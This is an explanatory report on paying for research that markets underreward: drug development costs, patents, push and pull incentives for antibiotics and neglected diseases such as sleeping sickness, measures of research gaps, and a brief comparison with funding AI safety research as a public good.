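# Antibiotics, Neglected Diseases and AI Safety: Paying for Research the Market Does Not Reward

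## How research is paid for: patents, push and pull

Research on new medicines takes years, costs a great deal and usually fails. Companies do most of the later, more expensive work and recover the money through patents, which let them sell a successful drug without competition for a time. This works reasonably well where patients, insurers or governments can pay, but badly for new antibiotics, which doctors try to use sparingly, and for neglected diseases, the infections that mostly strike people too poor to buy treatment. For about three decades, governments and foundations have looked for other ways to pay for such medicines, including grants, purchase promises, tradable vouchers and subscriptions. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) may also be something the market rewards too little.

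### From laboratory to pharmacy

Sofosbuvir (brand name Sovaldi), a pill that cures hepatitis C, followed the usual route to market. Hepatitis C is a blood-borne virus that scars the liver. For about 25 years, treatment relied on injections of interferon, a protein whose side effects many patients could not tolerate. Much of sofosbuvir's financial history is public. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Price of Sovaldi* (2015) is based on more than 20,000 pages of company documents that two US senators obtained while investigating the drug's price.

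Development begins with discovery, the search for a compound that acts on the disease. In preclinical work, researchers then test the compound in the laboratory and in animals to learn how toxic it is and what dose might be safe. Pharmasset, a small company that four medical researchers founded in 1998, spent $770,000 on sofosbuvir in 2008 and $6.9 million in 2009, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Timeline of Key Events*.

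Trials in people then run through three phases, which the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes in *Step 3*. Phase 1 gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients. It adds safety data and helps researchers design phase 3 trials, but it is generally too small to establish that the drug works. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years, and can also reveal rarer side effects. If the regulator approves the drug, monitoring continues while it is on sale (phase 4).

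Sofosbuvir entered phase 3 in November 2011. That month, Pharmasset announced that in a phase 2 trial the drug had cured all 40 patients who had either of two hepatitis C strains. Gilead Sciences, whose own candidate drugs for the disease were doing poorly, agreed the same month to buy Pharmasset for $11.2 billion. Pharmasset had by then spent $62.4 million on the compound. Gilead reported spending another $880 million on research and development between 2012 and 2014, about 70% of it on clinical studies. That sum covers four treatments containing sofosbuvir, so it overstates the cost of developing sofosbuvir alone. The FDA approved the drug, under the brand name Sovaldi, on 6 December 2013.

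Gilead paid the $11.2 billion for the income it expected from Pharmasset's patents, not to fund research. Pharmasset's shareholders collected their return before the drug had earned anything. Most drug candidates never produce such a return. Pharmasset, for example, halted trials of a second hepatitis C compound a month after agreeing to the sale.

For typical costs, a single success is therefore a poor guide. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated averages from databases covering thousands of trial contracts, in 2018 dollars:

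| Stage | Average length (months) | People per trial | Cash cost per candidate ($ million) | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 31.2 | – | 11.8 | 68.0% |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 51 | 7.1 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 235 | 21.0 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 630 | 89.3 | 65.5% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | – | 2.6 | 88.3% |
| Phase 4 (after approval) | 36.6 | 708 | 40.9 | – |

The cash costs add up to $172.7 million for a drug that passes every stage, and phase 3 accounts for just over half. The chances in the right-hand column multiply to 8.5%, so eight or nine of every hundred candidates that enter preclinical work reach the market. To include the cost of failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divided the cost of each stage by the probability that a candidate at that stage eventually wins approval. Preclinical work, at $11.8 million per candidate, therefore costs about $139 million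 per approved drug ($11.8 million divided by 0.085). This adjustment raises the total to $515.8 million.

The rest of the cost is the return investors forgo while their money is tied up in a drug candidate, which the study set at 11% a year above inflation. On the study's averages, approval comes nearly ten years after preclinical work starts, so a dollar spent on the first day has to bring back almost three. This brings the full cost to $879.3 million. Early research therefore matters more to investors than its share of spending suggests. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), the longer government report behind the article, puts the preclinical stage at 7% of the cash cost but 40% of the full cost.

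These figures are uncertain. Published estimates run from $314 million to $4.46 billion per drug, and some critics reject the charge for waiting altogether, arguing that research is a regular business cost for a company that depends on innovation. Applied Clinical Trials (2025) reported on a later study in which mean costs were always well above the median, partly because of a few very expensive programmes. In the Sertkaya estimates, drugs against infections were the cheapest of the 13 groups to develop, at $378.7 million, so unusually high development costs are unlikely to be what keeps companies away from antibiotics.

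### What a patent rewards

A patent is a right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, generally for twenty years (Congressional Research Service, *Pharmaceutical Patenting Practices*). The public accepts high prices for a while in exchange for an invention that might otherwise not exist, with cheap copies to follow. Because inventors file for patents long before the first sale, trials and review use up part of the term. US law can restore up to five years of it, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the extension may not carry protection beyond fourteen years after approval. Sofosbuvir still kept a long period of protection because it moved through trials quickly. I-MAK, a campaign group that challenged Gilead's patents, lists one that runs until March 2029, more than fifteen years after the drug's approval.

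Pharmasset had calculated that manufacturing would cost between 0.9% and 1.5% of the revenue from each course of treatment. At that margin, rivals would quickly have driven the price down if patents had not stopped them. When the generic manufacturer Teva sought permission to sell a copy before the patents expired, Gilead sued for infringement (Gilead Sciences, 2018). Under patent protection, Sovaldi brought in $10.3 billion in 2014, its first full year on sale, close to what Gilead had paid to buy Pharmasset.

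A patent's return depends on what buyers will pay. Pharmasset had planned to charge roughly $36,000 for a twelve-week course, and Gilead's advisers modelled prices of $55,000 to $75,000 before Gilead bought the company. Gilead eventually charged $84,000. The Senate Finance Committee concluded from Gilead's internal documents that the company sought to maximise revenue, and that recovering the cost of the acquisition and the research was not a key consideration. Gilead defended the price by comparing the cost per cured patient with that of older treatments (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2015). PBS's *Maker of 1000 hepatitis C pill was focused on profits not patients* reported the industry's reply that high prices reflect the cost of research and that cures spare patients hospital stays and liver transplants. Both accounts can be true. Companies invest because they expect to earn back their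 research costs, but once the drug exists, its price depends on what a cure is worth to those who can pay.

A drug's benefit to society can differ from what its maker earns. Because Sovaldi, Gilead's hepatitis C drug, cost $84,000 a course, at least 27 state programmes of Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, limited it to the sickest patients. In 2014 Medicaid treated just 2.4% of the enrollees it believed to have the disease. The others would have benefited a good deal from a cure, but Gilead earned nothing from patients who went untreated. Ability to pay also influences what companies choose to research. Strains of hepatitis C vary by region, and the Senate Finance Committee found that manufacturers had concentrated on those common in developed countries.

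Consider a hypothetical treatment that would cost $900 million to develop, including the cost of failed attempts and of waiting for returns. It would bring health gains worth $3 billion to people who can pay a total of $500 million. The research is worth doing, but no company that depends on sales will do it, because it would lose money.

Even if every patient were rich, the seller of a drug could not charge for all of its benefits. A spillover is a gain or loss to someone outside the transaction. Hepatitis C, for example, spreads through shared needles, so curing one person protects others who pay nothing for the cure. A public good is a benefit that nobody can withhold from others and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the eradication of a disease as an example. Free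 riding means enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A government free rides if it contributes nothing to an eradication campaign, since its citizens will still be safe once the disease is gone. If enough governments do this, the campaign runs short of money.

A pill is a private good, because a pharmacist can refuse to hand it over and only one patient can swallow it. The knowledge of how to make the pill is much closer to a public good, because any number of manufacturers can use it at once. A patent temporarily restricts who can use that knowledge. This lets the inventor earn money from it, but it also keeps the pill from some patients whom a manufacturer could have treated at very little cost.

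### Push funding and pull incentives

Where sales will not cover the cost of research, a government or foundation can add money before or after the result. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for research before any result exists. If the drug fails, the funder loses its contribution and the researchers owe nothing. Down To Earth's *Current investments are not enough, need to be supplemented*, an article on antibiotic financing, describes push funding as a way for the funder to share the risk of failure. A pull incentive is a reward that the sponsor pays only once a developer has delivered a specified result, so the developer and its investors bear the loss if the research fails.

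A patent resembles a pull incentive whose size depends on the market. Sofosbuvir also received push funding, a federal grant of $244,479, but it can hardly have mattered compared with the expected revenue.

A pull incentive shifts the risk of failure from the sponsor to investors, who charge for bearing it. On the averages above, a funder that paid the full cost of candidates from the preclinical stage onward would have to start about twelve to see one approved. The sponsor of a pull incentive pays only for the one success, but if that reward is the developer's only income, it must also cover the eleven failures and the years of waiting. The relevant figure is then closer to $879 million than to $173 million.

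The choice between push and pull funding also affects who can take part and who has to judge which projects are promising. A small company without savings may run out of money long before it can claim a reward, whereas a grant covers expenses as they arise. A grant-maker, however, has to pick projects in advance, often knowing less about them than the applicants do. The sponsor of a pull incentive can leave that choice to the developers, but it must describe the desired result precisely, set a reward large enough to attract companies without being wasteful, and persuade them that it will still pay a decade later.

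Either approach can leave a company wanting to sell as much as possible. This is a problem for antibiotics, because heavy use helps bacteria evolve resistance. Delinkage means separating a developer's income from the quantity sold. *Incentivising New Antibiotics* (Brassel, 2023) describes a fully delinked pull incentive in which payers give the manufacturer a subscription payment fixed in advance. A health service owes the same amount whether doctors treat fifty patients or five thousand, so the company gains nothing by urging wider use. Some pull incentives are not delinked. If a sponsor promises to top up the price of each dose, it pays only for a finished product, but the developer's income still rises with every sale.

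### AI safety research as a possible parallel

Blomquist and colleagues use the term "AI safety" for measures to prevent accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI systems. AI safety research includes a good deal of basic science. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences lists among its priorities finding out why trained systems pursue goals that go wrong in unfamiliar conditions, building tests that predict how a system will behave in real use, and overseeing systems whose work people can no longer check directly.

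Companies have good commercial reasons to do some AI safety work. A developer whose chatbot gives customers dangerous advice will lose customers, so fixing the fault protects its income. Safety work is commercially unrewarded when it lowers the risks of AI but adds little to the income of whoever pays for it. A freely published test that exposes dangerous behaviour in any developer's system would often qualify, because competitors and the public receive most of the benefit. But the same work could become profitable if a law or a large customer began to require the test. Schmidt Sciences maintains that commercial incentives are often weaker for foundational safety science than for improving products, especially where the benefits are diffuse or distant. That is plausible, but it is also an argument for the kind of grant that Schmidt Sciences makes, and it needs evidence from how companies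 spend their money.

Drug research is a possible precedent for funding AI safety because both fields may produce large social benefits that the developer cannot charge for. A company that prevents an AI disaster cannot charge everyone who was spared, just as the seller of a hepatitis C cure cannot charge the people whom its patients no longer infect. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may undersupply AI safety for this reason, since each company pays for its own precautions while the benefits spread to all, and each can hope to gain from the precautions of others. They add that safety research is often entangled with research that makes AI more capable, so work done in the name of safety may yield something a company can sell. This complication has no close counterpart in medicine. Whether the precedent holds therefore depends on how much safety research developers already fund in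 their own interest, and on whether a sponsor could specify a safety result as exactly as a regulator can specify a successful drug trial.

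## Why tropical medicines and antibiotics earn too little

New drugs for tropical diseases and new antibiotics both tend to earn less than they cost to develop, but for different reasons. Around 2000, sleeping sickness threatened tens of millions of Africans, few of whom could afford treatment. In American and European hospitals, insurers or governments usually pay to treat patients with resistant infections, but a new antibiotic still sells poorly because doctors use it rarely and briefly and can often choose a much cheaper drug. Aid for poor patients can therefore help a good deal with sleeping sickness without making new antibiotics more profitable.

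### Sleeping sickness: patients who cannot pay

Sleeping sickness is a parasitic infection that tsetse flies spread in sub-Saharan Africa. In the second stage, the parasite invades the nervous system, and untreated patients fall into a coma and die. For decades the standard drug for this stage was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound. It killed about 5% of the people who received it and, by the end of the 1990s, failed in up to 30% of patients in some areas (Simarro, Franco and colleagues, 2012, *Update on field use of the available drugs*).

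A safer drug, eflornithine, already existed. *The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* (Ebikeme, 2014) recounts how scientists at the Merrell Research Institute designed it in the 1970s to treat cancer. It did little against tumours, but the biochemist Cyrus Bacchi found that it cured infected mice, and a Belgian project then tried it on patients in southern Sudan. The US regulator approved it for sleeping sickness in 1990. Its invention had been funded in the hope of selling a cancer drug, so recovering research costs was much less of a problem than for a drug developed from scratch.

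The manufacturer nevertheless stopped making eflornithine in 1995 because the drug was unprofitable, according to *Supply of sleeping sickness drugs confirmed*, by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Corty's *Human African Trypanosomiasis* also gives 1995 and describes the drug as too expensive for African populations, while Ebikeme dates the halt to 1999. The World Health Organization (WHO) and MSF looked for another company to take over production and found none (Eperon, Balasegaram and colleagues, 2014, *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*). Then, in 2000, Bristol-Myers Squibb brought out an eflornithine cream that slows the growth of women's facial hair, so companies evidently could make the compound when the customers had money.

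The cream caused a scandal, and in May 2001 Aventis, the original manufacturer's successor, agreed to donate eflornithine and two other drugs. UN News' *UN health agency, drug company team up to fight sleeping sickness* put the company's commitment at $25 million over five years and reported that only about 10% of sufferers were receiving proper treatment. MSF's *Supply of Sleeping Sickness Drugs Secured* (2001) estimated that 500,000 people had the disease, while *Sleeping Sickness at the Crossroads* gives a figure of 300,000 suspected cases at the time. Official reports counted far fewer, including 16,614 second-stage cases in 2001.

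Most patients still did not get eflornithine after it became free. Each course required 14 litres of sterile saline and 56 infusions over 14 days. Simarro and colleagues estimate that a course cost €554 in 2010 prices, including supplies and transport, compared with the €28 programmes spent on an average second-stage patient in 2001. Between 2001 and 2006, only 12% of second-stage patients received the drug. Its use rose after WHO began to supply free kits and train staff, and again after researchers showed that a combination with another drug, nifurtimox, needed just 14 infusions. By 2010, 88% of patients received eflornithine, alone or in combination, and deaths from the treatment itself had fallen from an estimated 830 in 2001 to 32.

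Even if a donor had paid for every patient, a manufacturer would have earned very little. Treating all the second-stage sleeping sickness patients reported in 2001, at €554 each, would have cost about €9 million, and much of that would have gone to things other than the drug. Eperon and colleagues regard donation as a pragmatic solution because they consider the market too small for competition between generic manufacturers to secure supplies. The market has since shrunk. *The household burden of sleeping sickness* cites 546 reported cases in 2024 of the form that accounts for nearly all infections.

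### Antibiotics: patients who can pay but buy little

Antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020 brought in an average of $46 million a year worldwide, and half of them earned $16 million or less, according to figures cited in *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics* (Evans, Meyer and Conti, 2024). By comparison, the anti-inflammatory drug Humira had $62 billion in sales in its first decade.

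Antibiotics earn little partly because a course generally lasts between 3 and 21 days, whereas a patient may take a diabetes drug for life. A short treatment can still be lucrative if the price is high enough, as it was for sofosbuvir, which cures hepatitis C in twelve weeks. But antibiotic prices stay low because cheap older drugs, whose patents have expired, still cure most infections. Six of the ten best-selling antibiotics in the United States in 2022 were generics, and the ten together had sales of only $1.6 billion.

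New antibiotics also seldom come with proof that they work better, because companies usually test them in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a drug is not meaningfully worse than an existing one. Such a result gives doctors and insurers little reason to pay more. American insurers also often pay a hospital one sum for a patient's whole treatment, drugs included, so an expensive antibiotic leaves the hospital with less money for everything else.

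A company can sometimes overcome this by charging a high price. *Historicising the “Empty Pipeline”* (Wells, Alas Portillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cubist charged about $1,500 for a ten-day course of daptomycin, which treats MRSA, a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics and spreads in hospitals. Cubist justified the price by pointing to shorter hospital stays than with vancomycin, an old generic, and sales reached $967 million in 2013. The same strategy failed for plazomicin, which the US regulator approved in 2018. Its maker, Achaogen, charged $4,955 a course when alternatives cost between $21 and $56 a day. Achaogen sold $0.8 million worth of the drug that year and went bankrupt the next.

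Stewardship, the practice of restricting antibiotics to slow the spread of resistance, cuts sales further. Good practice is to reserve an effective new antibiotic for patients whom older ones have failed, so the better the drug, the more reason doctors have to hold it back. Burnett describes the dilemma in *Antibiotics Are an Economic Failure*. If doctors hold the drug in reserve, it sells few doses before its patent runs out and generic manufacturers take the later sales, but if they prescribe it widely, bacteria become resistant sooner and sales fall.

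A hospital benefits from having a reserve antibiotic on hand even in a year when no patient needs it, but a company paid by the dose earns nothing for this benefit.

### What one antibiotic project is worth

Investors judge a project by setting its costs against its likely income, after allowing for risk and delay. The standard measure is risk-adjusted net present value (rNPV):

rNPV = Σ pₜ × CFₜ ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

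CFₜ is the payment t years from now, positive if money comes in and negative if it goes out, and pₜ is the probability that the project survives long enough for that payment to happen. The discount rate, r, is the annual return that investors require. Σ means adding up the results for every payment. If the total is negative, investors would do better to put their money elsewhere.

The example below uses the costs, durations and success rates from a 2020 WHO model of antibiotic development, as Evans and colleagues summarise it. The discount rate is 11%, as in several earlier models. Sales follow the base case of Evans and colleagues, in which they peak at $50 million a year from the second year. For simplicity, the company pays for each stage when that stage begins, sells $25 million of the drug in its first year on the market and the peak amount in each of the next nine, and spends nothing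 on manufacturing.

| Item | Length (years) | Amount ($ million) | Chance of success | Chance of getting this far | Discount factor | Contribution to rNPV ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical | 3.8 | –14.7 | 36.7% | 100% | 1.00 | –14.7 |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | –10.1 | 61.0% | 36.7% | 0.67 | –2.5 |
| Phase 2 | 1.9 | –26.3 | 45.6% | 22.4% | 0.58 | –3.4 |
| Phase 3 | 2.0 | –96.3 | 69.1% | 10.2% | 0.47 | –4.6 |
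| Regulatory review | 1.1 | –15.5 | 87.5% | 7.1% | 0.38 | –0.4 |
| Launch and later studies | – | –95.4 | – | 6.2% | 0.34 | –2.0 |
| Ten years of sales (value at launch) | 10 | +271.9 | – | 6.2% | 0.34 | +5.7 |
| Total | | | | | | –21.9 |

The project loses $21.9 million. Ten years of sales total $475 million, but they are worth only $272 million at launch because most of the money arrives years later. The drug has a 6.2% chance of reaching the market, which reduces the expected value to $16.8 million. Discounting that over the ten years of development before launch reduces it to $5.7 million.

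Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Change | rNPV ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | –21.9 |
| Discovery and preclinical work cost nothing | –7.2 |
| Discovery and preclinical work take half as long | –23.5 |
| Twice as many candidates pass preclinical work | –29.1 |
| Every clinical trial and the regulatory review succeed | –19.5 |
| Phase 3 costs half as much | –19.6 |
| Discount rate of 5% | –20.0 |
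| Peak sales of $184 million a year | –6.6 |
| Peak sales of $500 million a year | +29.6 |

Faster or more reliable discovery makes the result worse because it brings more antibiotics to human trials, or brings them there sooner, and companies can expect to lose money by developing them from that point. On these inputs, a company given an antibiotic ready for its first trial in people would expect to lose $29 million by developing it. A sensible company would stop before the trials began, but then it would have no drug. Even if the free candidate were certain to pass every trial, the company would lose $19 million, since sales of $50 million a year cannot repay the later trials and the launch at an 11% return.

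Low revenues limit what artificial intelligence can do for antibiotics by improving discovery alone. César de la Fuente of the University of Pennsylvania has called the discovery problem "essentially solved", in an interview that Burnett quotes, and Burnett concludes that the obstacles are now mainly social and economic. Cheaper discovery would still help. If discovery and preclinical work cost nothing, the peak annual sales needed to break even would fall from $241 million to $113 million. A 2021 estimate that Evans and colleagues cite put the likely peak for a new antibiotic between $127 million and $184 million. A drug with those sales could then make a profit, but the revenues of recent antibiotics suggest that few would sell that well.

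Discovery could also raise sales by producing drugs that doctors have less reason to hold back. Burnett's example is gepotidacin, GlaxoSmithKline's (GSK) drug for urinary tract infections and gonorrhoea. It blocks two bacterial enzymes, and bacteria need mutations in both to resist it. Both infections are common and increasingly resistant to older treatments, so the drug has a large potential market. But it took 18 years to get from discovery to market, and one US government agency alone contributed $200 million. It is not yet clear whether the drug will be profitable.

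### The income investors would need

Evans and colleagues approach the problem from the other end and calculate how much income would make an antibiotic worth developing. Their measure is the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's net present value is exactly zero. They model a reward that a government pays every year for ten years after approval:

| Return to investors | Annual payment | Total over ten years |
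|---|---|---|
| 6% | $150 million | $1.5 billion |
| 11% | $260 million | $2.6 billion |
| 18% | $500 million | $5.0 billion |

The $260 million needed for an 11% return is close to the $241 million in peak sales at which the example above breaks even, and more than five times what recent antibiotics have earned on average. Evans and colleagues prefer 11% because it slightly exceeds the industry's average cost of capital, which they put at 10.5%. The right rate is debatable, since surveys suggest that venture capitalists want around 20%, while some estimates of life science companies' actual returns are as low as 4% to 6%.

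Small companies that depend on venture capital develop at least 80% of prospective antibiotics. Evans and colleagues illustrate how venture investors think with a hypothetical fund that puts $20 million into each of five companies. Three fail, one returns the original stake, and one returns $220 million, eleven times the investment. The fund earns about 19% a year over five years. By that standard, an antibiotic company that has spent $50 million would have to sell for roughly $600 million, which Evans and colleagues consider unrealistic.

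In the paper's model, the chance of passing each trial affects the required reward considerably more than the cost of the trial does. Perfect success rates barely help in the example above because a successful drug there earns only $50 million a year, too little to pay for itself. When a successful drug earns $260 million a year, every extra success is valuable.

### Is the science to blame?

Companies might also have given up on antibiotics because they could not find new ones. In 1995 scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, and several companies returned to the field hoping to find new drug targets. GSK evaluated more than 300 bacterial genes over seven years, as it reported in *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007). Its researchers found that bacteria could not live without 160 of them, according to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*. They then ran 70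 high-throughput screens, in which robots test a company's whole collection of compounds against a single target. Only 16 screens produced a hit (a compound with some activity), and five led to a compound good enough to develop further.

Other companies fared no better. Slides from the Foundation for Science and Technology (2014) put Pfizer's success rate at 6.5% (four leads from 62 screens), compared with 7% for GSK and an industry average of 80% across all types of disease. AstraZeneca ran another 65 screening campaigns between 2001 and 2010, according to *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*. *Antibacterial Discovery* attributes the poor results to the compounds that companies screened. Antibiotics are often large, complicated molecules, and company collections held little that resembled them. Most of the compounds also penetrated Gram-negative bacteria poorly, since these have an additional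 outer membrane.

Evans and colleagues argue that antibiotics pose no particular technical difficulty. They note that tests in infected animals predict results in patients quite well, and that antibiotics have historically done better than other drugs in clinical trials, though worse in preclinical work. This is a fair description of development, but a success rate of 7%, against an industry average of 80%, is good evidence that discovery was unusually hard. Their model starts once a company has found a hit, and 54 of GSK's 70 screens found none. Including the cost of finding a hit would raise the income that a new antibiotic needs.

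The scientific difficulty shown by the GSK result can explain why few new antibiotics appear, and it makes the economic problem worse. It does not explain why the new antibiotics sell so little. Achaogen did not prosper even with an approved drug, so discovery cannot be the only obstacle.

### Did antibiotic markets really fail?

Wells and colleagues, a group led by historians, question this diagnosis. They say that antibiotic research between the 1940s and the 1970s relied on public laboratories as well as companies, and that the two shared knowledge fairly freely. From about 1980, governments closed research centres, and companies concentrated on cancer and chronic disease to increase returns to shareholders. People began to speak of an "empty pipeline" for antibiotics only in the mid-1990s, and the phrase was not common until about 2010. Of 92 articles on antibiotic innovation from 1995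 to 2005, 77% came from universities in high-income countries, 19% from industry and 1% from poorer countries.

Some critics argue that the antibiotic market was not in crisis when companies were leaving it. Worldwide antibiotic revenues grew from about $22 billion in 1998 to more than $25 billion in 2009. Roche decided against developing a successor to Rocephin even though the antibiotic was bringing in well over $1 billion a year. On this view, companies were leaving a profitable business for more profitable ones. The critics contend that calling this a market failure suited an industry facing expiring patents and public anger over the price of HIV drugs, because it led to subsidies and longer exclusivity instead of a debate about patents. They argue that it also suited rich countries, whose priority was new drugs, while much of the world lacked access to existing ones. Eflornithine supports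 the point about access, because patients went without the drug even though it existed.

The critics are right that developers can leave a profitable market, but rising total revenue is weak evidence of what the next antibiotic would earn. Evans and colleagues cite figures showing that revenue from antibiotics still under patent fell from $19 billion in 1999 to $8 billion in 2021. Wells and colleagues themselves report that generics often held prices down and that two newer antibiotics, Teflaro and Nuzyra, earned $66 million and $58 million in their first nine quarters. Industry has an interest in the claim that antibiotics earn too little, which is a good reason to check its figures but doesn't make them wrong.

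The historians are more persuasive about how large the rewards must be. They note that a drug expected to sell $500 million a year would have counted as a worthwhile investment in 2000, but a company today may compare it with products that earn many times as much. Published estimates of the reward needed for one antibiotic rose from $0.8–1.3 billion in 2016 to $2.2–4.8 billion in 2022. These estimates are not fully comparable, because the company would keep some income from sales under the earlier one but not under the later one. But if a reward has to match the best alternative investment, it will tend to rise as the alternatives become more profitable.

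Wells and colleagues want a wider mix of developers, including publicly funded ones, and point to China's direct state investment as one model. A public developer could accept a lower return. In the example above, cutting the discount rate from 11% to 5% lowers the peak sales needed to break even from $241 million to $124 million a year. But $124 million is still more than twice what new antibiotics earn on average, so a public developer would also need funding beyond sales.

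## Measuring how much research is missing

Companies avoid antibiotics and medicines for tropical diseases because they expect low earnings from them. Nobody can count the drugs that more funding would have produced, so researchers use indirect measures of how much useful research goes undone. They compare research spending with the harm diseases cause, count the medicines that reach the market, or track funding and the drug candidates still in development.

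### The 10/90 gap

The best-known figure goes back to the Commission on Health Research for Development (1990), an independent international group that spent two years reviewing information, running a survey and holding regional workshops. Martello called the exercise the first of its kind in *International Group Brings Inequities Of Health Research To World's Attention*. The Commission estimated that the world spent $30 billion on health research in 1986, and that $1.6 billion of this, about 5%, went specifically to the health problems of developing countries. Those countries suffered 93% of the world's preventable mortality, measured in years of potential life lost, which gives a child's death more weight than an old person's.

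Dividing the money by the years lost gives spending per unit of harm. Developing countries had $1.6 billion for 93% of the lost years, or about $17 million per percentage point. The remaining $28.4 billion was for the other 7%, or about $4.1 billion per point. The ratio is roughly 236 to 1, consistent with the Commission's figure of more than 200 to 1.

These figures later became a slogan. The Global Forum for Health Research, a foundation that began work in 1998, set out to correct what it called the "10/90 gap", according to Eberlee (2001), in *Prioritizing International Health*. The Forum said that less than 10% of research spending went to the conditions behind 90% of the world's disease burden, a measure that includes illness and disability as well as death. *Fighting the 10/90 Gap*, by Lewis, quotes a different version from Els Torreele, who worked on the plans for a new non-profit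 drug developer, in which the 90% referred to the share of the world's population. The Commission's figures had not measured research spending against either disease burden or population.

Rafols, Yegros and colleagues note in *Why are global health needs unmet by research efforts?* that people have long disputed the slogan's accuracy. One critic, Philip Stevens of the International Policy Network, a free-market think tank, argued in *Diseases of Poverty and the 10/90 Gap* (2004) that poor and rich countries share most of their diseases. Research on heart disease or diabetes in the United States can eventually help patients in India, even though nobody would classify it as research for developing countries. Stevens also pointed out that many deaths in poor countries are from illnesses that existing medicines can prevent or cure. More research would do little for patients who cannot get those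 medicines.

Both objections weaken the slogan as a measure of missing research, but they apply much less to diseases such as sleeping sickness, which have no counterpart in rich countries and whose standard drug was deadly.

A ratio of spending to burden can also misleadingly make a disease look overfunded. Funders spent $26.4 million on sleeping sickness research in 2022, or about $48,000 for each of the 546 cases of the main form reported in 2024. But the research had a good chance of producing something valuable. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets (Anderson, 2026, *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers*). How much to spend on a disease depends on how many people are ill, what research could still achieve and how much it would cost.

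### Counting new medicines

Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues (2002), in *Drug Development for Neglected Diseases*, counted new drugs instead of measuring spending. Between 1975 and 1999, companies launched 1,393 new chemical entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had marketed before. Only 16 were for tropical diseases (13) or tuberculosis (three).

Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The Drug and Vaccine Landscape for Neglected Diseases*, repeated the exercise for 2000 to 2011. They used a longer list of 49 neglected diseases and a broader definition of a new product, which included vaccines, new formulations and new uses for old drugs as well as new chemical entities.

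| | 1975–1999 | 2000–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities, all diseases | 1,393 | 336 |
| New chemical entities for neglected diseases | 16 | 4 |
| Share | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| All new products, all diseases | – | 850 |
| All new products for neglected diseases | – | 37 |
| Share | – | 4.4% |

Whether things improved after 2000 depends on which products are counted. The share of new chemical entities that were for neglected diseases hardly changed, and three of the four in the later period were for malaria. The broader count looks better because it includes 25 new formulations or uses and eight vaccines or other biological products.

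The broader definition is probably closer to what matters to patients. For example, the combination of eflornithine and nifurtimox made sleeping sickness much easier to treat, though it contained no new chemical entity. But eflornithine itself would count as a success from its approval in 1990, even though most patients went without it for years.

The counts are also less exact than they appear. In *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*, Cohen, Dibner and Wilson (2010) applied the method of Trouiller and colleagues to the same years and found 32 new chemical entities instead of 16. With a wider list of neglected diseases, they found 46 new drugs. Even 32 would be only 2.3% of the total, so the conclusion that neglected diseases received few new drugs still holds. But claims about trends are harder to defend when two teams using the same method can differ by a factor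 of two. The counts also depend on their cut-off dates. Bedaquiline, a new type of tuberculosis drug, won US approval in December 2012, a year too late for Pedrique and colleagues to include it. It would have raised their count of new chemical entities from four to five.

### Following the money

New medicines appear many years after the research that produced them, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of recent funding. G-FINDER, an annual survey of funders and developers that began in 2007, tracks funding for neglected disease research, but AI safety research has no equivalent. Impact Global Health, formerly Policy Cures Research, runs the survey, and the Gates Foundation has paid for most of the work.

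Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2023) sets out three tests for what G-FINDER counts. The disease must disproportionately affect people in low- and middle-income countries, there must be a need for new products, and the commercial market must be too small to attract industry. The survey team applies these tests to each type of product as well as to each disease. For instance, it counts dengue drugs but stopped counting dengue vaccines after 2012 because commercial funding for them had grown strongly. The G-FINDER total therefore leaves out research that the market already supports, and it can fall because a market has appeared.

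The survey covers work from basic research to studies of newly approved products. It excludes research on health systems, the delivery of treatment and routine disease surveillance.

Double counting is a risk because much of the money passes through intermediaries. Japan's GHIT Fund, for example, received $47 million in 2023 from the Japanese government, companies and foundations, and it gives grants to research projects. Including both the payments to the fund and the grants it makes would count the same dollars twice. The survey team compares what funders report paying with what recipients report receiving, and includes only the original funder's payment in the global total.

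Some organisations do not respond to the survey every year. According to Our World in Data's *Funding for technology* (2026), the survey team prioritises large funders when it follows up on missing replies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Policy Cures Research (2021) still obtained data from funders that had provided nearly 96% of total funding in 2018. The team also publishes "participation-adjusted" changes in funding, which compare only the organisations that reported in both years.

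Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) put the total for 2023 at $4.17 billion. After inflation, that was $29 million less than in 2022, or $70 million less on the participation-adjusted measure, and nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. HIV, tuberculosis and malaria received 80% of the funding assigned to particular diseases, while trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. Governments provided 63% of the total, a record low, and philanthropic funding rose by $125 million to $929 million. According to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026), the newest data, published in November 2025, show that funding fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, or a little over 2%, the third annual fall in a row.

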